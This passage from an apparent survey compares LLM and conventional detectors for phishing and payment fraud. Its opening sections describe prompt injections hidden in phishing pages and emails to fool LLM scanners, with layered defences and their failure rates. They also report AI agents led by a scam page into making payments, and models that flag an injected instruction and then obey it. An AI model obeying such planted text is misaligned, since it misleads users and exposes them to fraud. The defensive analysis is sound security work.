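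### Three layers of defence

InjectDefuser's first layer marks the page's content as untrusted. The program puts the content between markers containing an identifier the phisher can't predict, and the prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence, never as instructions. The prompt also warns the model about innocent explanations. The program splits the address into its parts so the model can see which domain the page really belongs to.

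In the second layer, the program identifies the brand the page appears to represent, looks up that brand's genuine domains in a list and adds them to the prompt. A page that looks like Microsoft's login but isn't on a Microsoft domain is then suspicious regardless of its text.

In the third layer, a program checks that the answer has the required fields and that each contains the right type of value. It repairs small errors and treats large ones as possible signs of manipulation. This protects against unreadable answers, but it can't detect a well-formed answer that is wrong.

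Koide and colleagues tested all three layers together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The first layer relies on the model obeying the operator rather than the page, which may be why Llama still failed on 61.7% of the constructed pages. Grok failed more often with the defence (8.0%) than with the detailed prompt (2.0%) on 200 samples that gave the attacker much less room for text.

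The brand check is a sounder approach because it gives the model evidence that the phisher didn't write. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* offers some support for this. The security company found a fake site for DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracker, with hidden text presenting it as the official site, and showed it to 26 LLMs. When the models also received the official site, none of them accepted the fake. Without it, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. These results cover only one site, so they can't be used to estimate how often newer models fail.

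A list of genuine domains helps only with the brands on it, and someone has to keep it up to date. The ten brands in the main test are among the most famous in the world. A list may not include a regional bank or small employer whose login page a phisher copies.

Two other approaches have less evidence to support them. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes an LLM agent that uses memory and outside tools. Under injection, the agent's recall fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, while a plain LLM's fell from 0.80 to 0.52. However, accuracy fell by more than recall in both systems, by 10 points for the agent and 33 for the plain LLM. That can't happen if the attack changed only the phishing pages, as the paper describes, so the figures from before and after the attack may come from different samples.

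An operator could also use a second LLM to check the page for injections before the first one reads it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's own models, points out that the second model also reads the phisher's text, so it may be open to the same manipulation.

### Real phishing pages

For a more realistic test, Koide and colleagues took 25 phishing pages that a public scanning service had recorded on a single day. Every model had recognised all 25 in every set-up. The researchers then made nine altered versions of each page, 225 in total. GPT-5 failed on 52.0% of these with the simple prompt and 8.9% with the defence.

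That 8.9% is about 30 times the 0.3% rate on the constructed pages. Using real pages may not fully explain the increase, because the mix of attacks also changed. The researchers used only attacks that offered innocent explanations, weakened the model's standards or exhausted its processing. Either way, 0.3% looks too optimistic as a guide to how GPT-5 would perform in real use.

A phisher who can test a page before using it needs only one version that works. GPT-5's 8.9% failure rate amounts to 20 of the 225 versions. Each page had nine versions, so the failures came from at least three of the 25 pages and at most 20. A phisher who tried all nine versions of each page would therefore have got between 12% and 80% of the pages past the defended detector. The researchers tested only fixed, single messages and left attackers who adapt to the defence for later work. Nobody seems to have published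 results on these pages for the strongest models of late 2026.

### False alarms and processing time

A defence could lower the attack success rate just by making the model flag everything as phishing. To check for this, Koide and colleagues ran the detectors on 250 ordinary websites, chosen at random from the less popular end of a list of a million domains.

| Model | Legitimate sites flagged, simple prompt | Detailed prompt | With defence |
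|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 7.6% | 25.2% |

With the defence, Gemma flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites, so its lower attack success rate came partly from a greater tendency to flag any site. GPT-5 made four errors with the simple prompt, two with the detailed one and three with the defence, but chance could easily produce these differences.

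Three errors in 250 are also too few to pin down GPT-5's false-positive rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.5%. Suppose it really is 1.2% and one page in a thousand is phishing. Even if GPT-5 caught every phishing page, its precision would be

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.012 × 0.999) = 7.7%

so at least 12 of every 13 alarms would be false. Over the whole range of plausible false-positive rates, the best possible precision runs from about 3% to about 30%. The paper describes false positives at this level as low, which is fair for a test set but not for a browser that blocks pages automatically.

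The defended GPT-5 detector took 14.65 seconds per site on average. The defence accounted for 3.08 seconds of that, not counting any extra time inside the model, and it added at least 573 tokens to the prompt, at a cost of about $0.0007. Dalton and colleagues' target for a browser was a few hundred milliseconds. A detector this slow could check pages that users have reported or another filter has flagged as doubtful, but it would take too long to check every page before it loads.

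### Lower success rates in other tests

Injection did much less damage in the email tests by Hasan and colleagues. They added six kinds of injected text to each of the 189 phishing emails that GPT-4o had reworded. GPT-4o missed 1.1% of the resulting emails, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9% and Grok-3 missed 1.6%. Without the injections, GPT-4o had missed 4.2% of the same emails and Claude 12.7%, so the added text made them easier for those two models to catch. A blunt message to the filter is probably suspicious, particularly in a short email.

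One of the six did better on 1,000 phishing emails in their original wording, where Grok missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude 1.3%. These figures include any emails the models would have missed anyway.

The results differ from those for the web pages partly because the researchers counted differently. Hasan and colleagues left out answers they couldn't read as a verdict, while Koide and colleagues counted them as successful attacks. The two studies also used different injections.

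Khodayari and colleagues also found low rates when they tested 100 injections from real websites on 13 models, with each page in four formats. Commercial models whose weights are not public followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs, while small open models followed it in up to 8% when given plain text. Nearly all of these injections told the model to drop its task and do something else, which is easier to recognise as an attack than a plausible claim about the page. In six runs, though, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

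The success rate therefore depends heavily on the injection, the task and the model. Koide and colleagues' figures are for messages written specifically to defeat a phishing detector, which is what a competent phisher would write.

### Conventional classifiers have other weaknesses

Koide and colleagues showed that LLM detectors have an additional weakness, but they didn't run a conventional classifier on the same pages, so the study doesn't show that LLM detectors are easier to fool overall. A random forest would probably have ignored most of the injected text, but a phisher trying to evade one would change something else.

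*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) tested that kind of attack. Its random forest and boosted trees separated unaltered phishing sites from legitimate ones almost perfectly, with ROC AUCs of 0.993 and 0.995. It then simulated an attacker who could alter a site's features, with a set cost for each change. The median cost of getting past either model was 2, on a scale where the lowest-cost single change was 1.

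Those changes were made only to the recorded features, whereas a real page must still work after it is changed. *CaFA* (2025) applied the idea to a real phishing page by making small changes to its address and HTML. The page looked and worked as before, but a neural classifier that relied on such features no longer detected it. Similarly, altered characters in spam texts severely weakened the word-counting classifiers but hardly affected most of the LLMs.

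None of these studies gave an attacker the same pages and the same amount of effort against each kind of detector, which a fair comparison would require. Conventional classifiers do have one practical advantage, because a phisher targeting language models can paste the same short injection into any number of sites without knowing which features a detector uses.

### What phishers have done so far

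Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites for injections aimed at LLM detectors and found no clear example, but there are some in email. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports on a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text meant to make an LLM classify it as harmless. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) describe a password-stealing campaign whose emails contained text apparently intended to distract AI scanners from the phishing. They work for the email security company Sublime, whose detector flagged the messages. A company can only report the attacks it noticed, so cases like this don't show how many got through.

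Scammers have also tried to influence AI systems that review advertisements. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam product page with 24 attempts to get such a system to approve it. The group knew of no confirmed case of this working against a system in actual use.

Explicit injections still seem to be rare. Bertiger and Wescott, also at Sublime, put them at under 1% of what the company was seeing in May 2026. Attackers more often hid harmless text in a message to make it look legitimate. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) records more than a million emails of this kind, aimed at both traditional and AI filters. Spammers used essentially the same trick against naive Bayes filters twenty years earlier, so the weakness isn't unique to LLMs.

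Phishers have also borrowed from prompt-injection research. Microsoft (2026) describes a large phishing campaign that used a concealment method from that research to hide words about money from ordinary email filters.

On the wider web, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion archived pages, or about eight in a million. They classified these and some from other sources by purpose, and none of the purposes was to evade a phishing detector. Many came from legitimate site owners who wanted to keep AI systems from copying their content, so an instruction to an AI is not proof of fraud. But an archive is a poor place to look for phishing, because phishing pages disappear quickly and can show harmless content to crawlers. Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found mostly crude attempts, but the number of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025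 and February 2026.

Some attackers now target the recipient's AI assistant instead of the filter. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Hidden text could lead an assistant to present a phishing email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. In Zscaler's tests of 26 models acting as autonomous agents, a real scam page got 4 of them to make a payment.

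Whether a defence is worth its false alarms also depends on how common injections are. Suppose a detector built on Gemma checks a million pages, 1,000 of them phishing, and every phishing page contains an injection as effective as those in the test on real pages. The defence would catch about 467 more phishing pages and wrongly flag about 187,000 more legitimate ones, or 400 extra false alarms for each extra phishing page caught. If only 1% of the phishing pages contained an injection, that ratio would rise to about 40,000. For GPT-5, the defence caused no measurable increase in false alarms, so it could be worth using even while injections are rare.

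## Card and bank transactions recorded as tables

A card payment contains almost none of the wording that gives away a scam text. The bank receives an amount, a time, a merchant, a code for the merchant's line of business, and some details of the card and device. A $60 payment to a shoe shop can look the same whether the cardholder or a thief made it, so most of the evidence is in the card's earlier payments. In *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, gives the example of a purchase in Boston. It becomes suspicious if the cardholder has just used the card at home in Palo Alto and usually buys quite different things.

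An LLM that recognises a fake toll notice from general knowledge has much less to go on in a table of transactions, and less time to decide. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering post from about 2023, roughly one online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Stripe's fraud filter, Radar, decides in under 100 milliseconds. The true outcome of a payment, and so its correct label, may not be known until long afterwards, according to *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at Visa.

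### How boosted trees split a table

Tree-based models such as XGBoost and LightGBM are common in the payments industry because they are fast and accurate, according to *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026). Suppose a bank has 1,000 past payments, ten of them fraudulent. To build a tree, the training program tries many cut-offs in every column and keeps the one that best separates fraudulent payments from the rest. The condition "less than five minutes since the card's last payment" might pick out 50 payments, eight of them fraudulent. Among those 50, "amount below $2" might pick out ten, seven of them fraudulent. A new payment that meets both conditions gets a high score.

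That tree misses three of the ten frauds. In gradient boosting, the program then adds more trees, and each one is fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BoostLLM*, write the combined score after R trees as

F(x) = η·f₁(x) + η·f₂(x) + … + η·f_R(x)

where f₁(x) is the first tree's output for payment x, and η is a small number, such as 0.1, that limits how much any one tree can change the score. For a yes-or-no question, the same formula as in logistic regression turns the total into a probability.

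Decision trees use the order of numbers, so they work equally well whether amounts are in dollars or cents. But someone has to create useful columns, such as the time since the last payment. Trees also handle merchants poorly, because merchants usually appear as arbitrary ID numbers.

### What a row loses as a sentence

To give the same payment to an LLM, a program writes it out in sentences: "The amount is 1.50. The minutes since the last payment is 3." The LLM then breaks the numbers into tokens. *VRLLM*, another Visa paper (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026), reports that Llama 3 splits 3125 into "312" and "5". The tokens themselves don't show that 3125 is larger than 987, so the model has to rely on what it learned about numbers in training. A single row also doesn't show what is normal on this payment network, which a tree learns from thousands of other rows.

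Wang and colleagues compared language models with XGBoost using different amounts of labelled data, averaging the results over nine general datasets, none of them about card fraud. With four or eight training examples, an ordinary fine-tuned Qwen3-4B (2025) had slightly higher average precision than XGBoost. XGBoost was ahead from 16 examples on and led by 83.0% to 78.4% with 512, though banks usually have far more labelled payments than that. The team's own method, which trains the LLM in boosting rounds and adds XGBoost's decision paths to the prompt, roughly matched XGBoost with 512 examples.

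### Ten features and twenty past transactions

In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) tested six open LLMs from 2025 on four public fraud datasets. They randomly drew 8,000 test transactions from each dataset, keeping roughly the original fraud rate.

| Dataset | What it contains | Features | Fraud rate | Frauds in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | Real European card payments, 2013 | 30 | 0.17% | about 14 |
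| CCFRAUD | Simulated card accounts | 7 | 6.0% | about 480 |
| IEEE-CIS | Real transactions | 393 | 3.5% | about 280 |
| PAYSIM | Simulated mobile-money transfers | 8 | 0.13% | 13 |

Given only the transaction, the LLMs did little better than chance. On IEEE-CIS, Qwen3-Next-80B caught 77% of the frauds, but its precision of 4% means it flagged at least 60% of all transactions. On PAYSIM, four of the six models caught every fraud, but their precision rounds to zero.

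The researchers first train a random forest on the remaining labelled transactions and keep the ten features most useful to it. For each new transaction, a program then finds past ones in the same categories, such as card type, and picks the 20 with the most similar numbers. The LLM receives these with their labels and rates the new transaction from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as fraud.

One fraudulent payment in IEEE-CIS was for about $12 and had a Gmail address. Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B rated it 2, because the amount was small and Gmail is a common provider. With examples, it raised the rating to 4, because most of the similar Gmail payments in the examples were fraudulent.

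The table gives F1 scores, with the LLM's unaided score before the arrow and its score with the method after it. TabM is a recent neural network for tabular data.

| Detector | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PAYSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.14 → 0.48 | 0.04 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.48 | 0.08 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.09 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.59 | 0.00 → 0.71 |
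| Gemma 3-27B | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0.03 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.01 → 0.44 | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The method helped all six LLMs on all four datasets, but TabM still outperformed them on every dataset. IEEE-CIS is the most informative dataset because it has real transactions, many features and a few hundred frauds in its test set. There, GPT-OSS-120B caught 68% of the frauds and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of legitimate transactions, while TabM caught 76% and wrongly flagged about 0.4%. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, about 5% of GPT-OSS-120B's alarms would be correct, compared with 17% of TabM's.

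On CCFRAUD, four of the six LLMs scored higher than XGBoost with the method's help, and the other two tied with it, but this may only reflect each detector's cut-off. The researchers trained XGBoost to give extra weight to fraud, and it caught 92% of the frauds at a precision of 32%, so a stricter cut-off might have raised its F1. They did not report average precision, which would have helped to settle this.

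### Fourteen frauds and a missing baseline

The CCF scores are based on very few frauds. At a fraud rate of 0.172%, 8,000 transactions would include about 14 frauds, and most of the published recall values fit that number. For example, a recall of 0.07 corresponds to detecting one of 14 frauds, 0.64 to nine, 0.79 to eleven and 0.93 to thirteen.

Converted to counts, the published scores show that XGBoost caught 12 of 14 frauds with one false alarm, for an F1 of 24/27, or 0.89. The random forest caught 11, also with one false alarm, for an F1 of 22/26, or 0.85. One more detection would have matched XGBoost's result. Gemma 3-27B also caught 11 but raised three false alarms, so its whole gap to the random forest comes from wrongly flagging two more legitimate transactions. With only 14 frauds in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for XGBoost's recall is about 57% to 98%.

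With the method, all six LLMs caught 11 of the 13 frauds in PAYSIM. The 20 transactions retrieved as examples were all fraudulent for each of those 11 and all legitimate for each of the other two. Tan and colleagues conclude that the LLMs often follow the majority label among the examples.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest conventional methods, does the same thing without an LLM by finding similar past cases and taking a vote. It would have caught the same 11 frauds. The study didn't include one, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the LLM and how much from the search. On PAYSIM, Qwen3-14B may have made the result worse, because it raised roughly 170 false alarms.

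The search also depends on a conventional classifier, at least on the two datasets with more than ten features. When the researchers picked ten features at random on IEEE-CIS instead of using the random forest's choice, Qwen's Matthews correlation (where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.60 to 0.32. An operator therefore needs a large set of labelled transactions and a trained random forest to use this method, and could already run a conventional detector with those. The LLM adds a written reason for each rating, which may help analysts who review flagged payments.

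Choosing the test transactions at random probably helped all the detectors. A thief may use a stolen card several times in an hour, and a random draw can put one of those payments in the test and leave the others available as examples. A test that used only transactions made after the examples would be harder.

The researchers also fine-tuned three of the LLMs on labelled transactions, without retrieved examples.

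| Model | CCFRAUD, retrieved examples | CCFRAUD, fine-tuned | IEEE-CIS, retrieved examples | IEEE-CIS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

On IEEE-CIS, fine-tuning raised precision to around 70% but reduced recall to between 28% and 41%. The fine-tuned models gave only a yes or no, so the researchers couldn't lower the cut-off to catch more fraud. These results are therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

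When given retrieved examples, the LLMs took between 1.2 and 20 seconds per transaction, not counting the time spent on retrieval. Even the fastest LLM took more than ten times as long as Radar.

### Orders that contain text

An online order contains more text for an LLM to read than a plain card payment. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used orders from a Chinese payments company that included customer names, email and delivery addresses, product descriptions and earlier orders. Customers fill in some of these fields themselves, so an attacker could use them for prompt injection.

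The researchers trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning. For each order, the model writes several answers, each with reasons and a verdict. A program scores each answer, mainly on whether the verdict is correct and slightly on whether it follows the format. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that order more likely. The researchers trained the models on 4,900 orders from 2023, about half of them fraudulent, and tested them on 5,000 from the first half of 2024, 9.6% of them fraudulent.

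| Model | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 29.0% | 27.6% | 0.149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 84.4% | 79.4% | 0.181 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 43.1% | 10.6% | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 42.5% | 10.0% | 0.360 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 46.0% | 12.7% | 0.347 |

The two untrained commercial models, both from 2025, flagged legitimate orders nearly as often as fraudulent ones, which is close to guessing. Flagging every order would have given an F1 of 0.175, higher than either model's.

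Training roughly doubled F1, but the best model still flagged one legitimate order in ten. If one order in 1,000 were fraudulent, only about one in 240 of the model's alarms would be correct. The time-ordered split makes this test harder and more realistic than Tan and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues credit the gains to fraud signals that standard features miss, but they tested no conventional classifier. XGBoost might have found the same signals in the many structured fields, such as the distance between the buyer's internet connection and the delivery address.

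After training, the written reasons from the largest model, with 14B parameters, became less reliable. A second LLM checked the reasons against the order data, and the share of the 14B model's answers without a factual error fell by 46.7 percentage points. For the two smaller models, that share stayed roughly the same, above 80%. In one answer, the 14B model described an email address as never used before, although the record showed that it first appeared 1,960 days earlier. Such errors undermine the main benefit of an LLM for a fraud analyst. Training had rewarded correct verdicts without checking the reasons.

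### A language model trained on billions of payments

In November 2026, Dou and colleagues reported fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, a small open LLM from 2024, on a far larger dataset of billions of labelled Visa transactions. They call the result VRLLM. A program calculates a score from the probabilities that VRLLM gives to "0" and "1" as the next token, so the model doesn't write an answer. This avoids the tied scores of LLMs that state a number in words, but it also means that the model gives no reasons.

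The table shows recall at the false-positive rate that Visa uses in practice but keeps secret. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

| Detector | Recall | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| LightGBM | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| DCNv2, a neural network for tables | 11.8% | 18.8% |
| Visa's production model | 37.5% | 35.2% |
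| VRLLM | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| Production model and VRLLM averaged | 45.9% | 38.7% |

This is the best result for an LLM on payment data, and it shows that language models can handle tables. But VRLLM beats the production model, a specialised neural network, by less than one point. Visa also doesn't say what the "positive" transactions are, though they are presumably fraudulent or suspicious.

The boosted trees probably did worse than they would in a well-run bank. The data has more than 50 million different merchant names, and XGBoost received each as an ID number in a single column. It could only split merchants by whether their ID was above or below a cut-off, and the order of the IDs is arbitrary. A common remedy is to replace each ID with the merchant's past fraud rate, but the researchers didn't try this.

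VRLLM, by contrast, received the names as text. It did consistently worse when the researchers replaced the names with meaningless IDs, and much worse when they started from random weights instead of Llama's. What Llama learned from ordinary text therefore helps with payments, perhaps because a name such as "Main Street Pharmacy" gives the model information about a shop it has never encountered. On merchants missing from the training data, VRLLM kept 81.5% of its usual recall, compared with 68.0% for the production model.

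In an early test with one million training examples, BERT had a recall of 8.2%, compared with 35.9% for the Llama model. The ranking was the opposite on phishing pages, where the encoder did best. Dou and colleagues trained the two models differently and say the test doesn't show that text generators are better in general.

When used without training, current general models, including GPT-6 Astra (2026), all had a recall of zero at Visa's false-positive rate. The researchers gave them 10,000 transactions, a tenth of them positive, and asked for scores from 1 to 1,000. GPT-6 Astra did separate the classes somewhat. Its scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.26 for positive transactions and 0.09 for the rest. But it used only 266 distinct scores, and any cut-off that caught even one positive transaction also flagged more negative ones than Visa allows.

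All of these tests ran offline. Fang and colleagues describe a Visa system that calls no LLM while scoring payments, because scores must be fast and repeatable. It uses LLMs only beforehand, to choose which signals to compute and how to group similar merchants. A small tree-based model then scores 1,000 transactions in one to two milliseconds. LLMs can also write rules for an existing fraud detector, as in *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026).

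### Stripe's model for payments

Stripe instead trained a transformer, the architecture LLMs use, on payments alone, so it has not learned ordinary language. Sands describes the first version as similar to BERT. A custom tokenizer turns card details, amounts and other fields into tokens, and the model fills in hidden fields during training. A second training stage places similar payments close together and unusual ones further away.

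The model takes in the current payment and the last few minutes of activity by a card, device or merchant. It produces a list of numbers for each payment or short series of payments, which smaller classifiers use to detect fraud. Decisions during a purchase have to take tens of milliseconds at most, and the model doesn't need to write out an answer.

Stripe first used it against card testing, in which criminals make many tiny payments to find out which stolen cards still work. Sands describes an attack of 200 nearly identical requests, one about every 40 seconds, hidden among a large retailer's ordinary sales. Each request looks harmless, but together they form a distinct cluster. Stripe reports that detection of such attacks on large businesses rose from 59% to 97%.

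Stripe doesn't seem to have published a false-positive rate for this result. Its launch announcement mentions only a 64% increase in detection, which is the same rise expressed as a ratio. *Stripe’s Fraud Detection and Prevention System Is Secretly Its Best Salesman*, an article by the financial-technology research firm WhiteSight, adds that false declines didn't rise, but it gives no figure, and Stripe's announcement doesn't make that claim. In 2026, Stripe said that custom versions of Radar find at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives, but again gave no rate.

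The missing false-positive rate matters because card-testing payments are rare even during an attack. Suppose a retailer takes 200,000 payments, 500 of them card tests, and the detector catches 97% of the tests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also block about 200 honest payments, and 71% of its alarms would be correct. At 1%, it would block about 2,000 honest payments, and only 20% of its alarms would be correct.

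It is also unclear how Stripe counted the attacks. Stripe explains in an earlier post that card networks supply no labels for card testing, so it has to create its own. Sands says Stripe first used the new model to suggest labels, which its experts checked, and that retraining the older classifier on these labels greatly improved it. Part of the gain may therefore come from better labels, which would help any classifier. If Stripe measured detection against the same labels, the count may also omit attacks that the new model couldn't recognise.

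The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Stripe released little performance data. It interprets the more detailed figures as showing large gains for big customers and roughly unchanged or slightly worse results for others.

Stripe had moved away from boosted trees by then. Radar had combined XGBoost with a neural network, and simply removing XGBoost would have cut recall by 1.5%. In 2022, the company replaced both with a larger neural network that trained in under two hours, 85% faster than before, though few companies process enough payments to do the same.

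### What a wrongly declined payment costs

Stripe reported in an engineering post that Radar as a whole wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments, a figure that predates the new model. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, about half of the payments Radar blocks at that rate are legitimate, even if it catches every fraud. Businesses processed $1.4 trillion through Stripe in 2024. At the same rate, Radar would have blocked about $1.4 billion in legitimate purchases, assuming they were of average size. Lin and colleagues' best model flagged 10% of legitimate orders, 100 times Radar's rate.

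WhiteSight reports that false declines cost US online retailers an estimated $81 billion a year, more than they lose to fraud, but it doesn't give a source for the estimate. The figure may be too high for retailers as a group, because a customer whose payment fails in one shop often buys from another. WhiteSight also reports that a Stripe product for getting payments approved recovered more than $6 billion in wrongly declined payments in 2024. Banks decline payments for reasons other than suspected fraud, so fraud filters may account for only part of that sum.

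When a shop wrongly declines an order, losing the customer can cost it more than losing the sale. *Design a Fraud Detection System (Stripe Radar / PayPal / Feedzai)*, an online engineering guide, cites a Stripe figure that a third of wrongly declined customers never return. It puts the fee for a disputed payment at $15 to $40, on top of the lost goods. Suppose a shop earns $10 on a $50 order, and a missed fraud costs it $40 in goods and a $20 fee. If the shop counts only the lost sale as the cost of a false alarm, it should decline the order when the chance of fraud is above 14%. If one wrongly declined customer in three would otherwise have brought in another $60 of profit, a false alarm costs $30 on average and the threshold rises to 33%.

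A shop can also ask for more proof instead of refusing the order. Stripe's Adaptive 3DS sends only buyers who seem suspicious to an extra check with their bank. Sands says fraud fell by 30% on average among US businesses using it with Stripe's checkout. A false alarm then delays an honest customer by a few seconds, unless the extra step makes them give up.

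## Speed and price in high-volume email

An email filter can take longer to check a message than a bank can take to approve a card payment, but it may have to check millions of messages, nearly all of them harmless. The operator pays for every check, so a small difference in price per email adds up.

### What sets the time and the price

Conventional classifiers need very little computing per email. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (Adjei and Ayivor, 2025) timed several detectors on one email at a time. Logistic regression took 0.067 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, took 0.855. DistilBERT, a small encoder, took 7.4 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The test's accuracy figures mean little, because GPT-4 wrote the fraudulent emails and the legitimate ones came from Enron's archive of 2001–2002, and even a word-counting model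 ranked every fraudulent email above every legitimate one.

DistilBERT takes 7.4 milliseconds per email, or about two hours for a million. At the cloud prices Adjei and Ayivor assume, that would cost $1.50 to $3. They underestimate the time needed to process 100,000 emails an hour for a year, allowing 205 GPU-hours when their own timing implies about 1,800.

An LLM is slower than a conventional classifier partly because it is far larger and partly because it writes its answer one token at a time. It processes the prompt's tokens together, but each token of the answer requires another pass through the model. When Thapa and colleagues ran open models on a Mac in 2025, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote about 12 tokens per second and the 32-billion-parameter version about 6.5. An answer of 100 tokens, the most they allowed, would take about 8 seconds with the smaller version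 and 15 with the larger.

Reasoning models take longer because they generate many more tokens. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, took 5.95 hours to classify the test emails, compared with 0.84 hours for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size, but its accuracy was higher, at 79% compared with 55%. Thapa and colleagues also calculate that conventional classifiers were 1.38 million times faster than the LLMs, but they don't state how many emails the LLMs classified, so readers can't check that ratio.

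Running a model remotely adds a delay unrelated to its size. *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) describes a logistic regression detector, offered as a web service, that responds in an average of 127 milliseconds. Almost all of that must be network and hosting time. An LLM can still run faster remotely, because the provider has much better hardware than most of its customers. In *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025), the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku (both 2024) took one to three minutes to process 100 emails, and locally run models took longer. Each commercial run cost one to three cents, or $100 to $300 per million emails.

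Providers charge separately for tokens read and tokens written, so the price of a verdict is

cost = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

Suppose the account-on-hold email and its instructions total 1,500 tokens and the verdict is 100 tokens. The table uses list prices for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from the website LLM Reference (2026), and for Jev, the decision model that Malik and colleagues tested, from its maker.

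| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost per million emails | With 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $700 | $3,200 |
| Jev | $0.042 / free | $63 | – |

The choice of model therefore matters much more than the general category "LLM". Newer models are somewhat cheaper. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for repeated input to Claude Opus 5.5, which it says is a twentieth of the normal price, so ordinary input costs $4 per million.

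Anthropic and Google both halve their models' prices for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests and waits for the results. On Opus 5, instructions repeated across prompts can cost a tenth of the usual price, but this discount doesn't apply to the email itself, which is new each time.

### How long each use can wait

Email can be delayed long enough for a slow check. Google's *early detection of phishing via delayed delivery* (2017) announced that Gmail could hold a suspicious message for up to four minutes while it ran further tests, and Google's *Help prevent phishing with pre-delivery message scanning* still describes a slight delay for such mail. An LLM check that takes ten seconds is well within that four-minute limit. Emails that employees have reported, or that an analyst will review the next morning, can wait long enough to qualify for the batch discount.

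A browser has only a few hundred milliseconds to block a page. For card payments, Mastercard says it produces its fraud score in under 50 milliseconds. Even a logistic regression model would take longer than that if it ran on the web service with the 127-millisecond response time.

A remote service can process many emails at once, so slow checks don't necessarily cause a backlog. Bista and colleagues describe a team that receives 50,000 emails a day, or one every 1.7 seconds on average. If each check takes ten seconds, about six will be running at any moment, and more at busy times. For mail delivery, price is usually a bigger obstacle than delay.

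False alarms can cost more than running either kind of model. Adjei and Ayivor put the cost of investigating one at $25. At that figure, a false-positive rate of 1% costs almost $250,000 per million emails, 25 times the price of the short Opus 5 verdicts in the table. Opus would recover its cost if it raised 400 fewer false alarms per million emails than a nearly free classifier, a difference of 0.04 percentage points. But LLMs haven't shown that advantage. In Bista and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned BERT raised fewer false alarms than Claude Sonnet 4 and caught more phishing.

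### Jev and three LLMs on 1,500 emails

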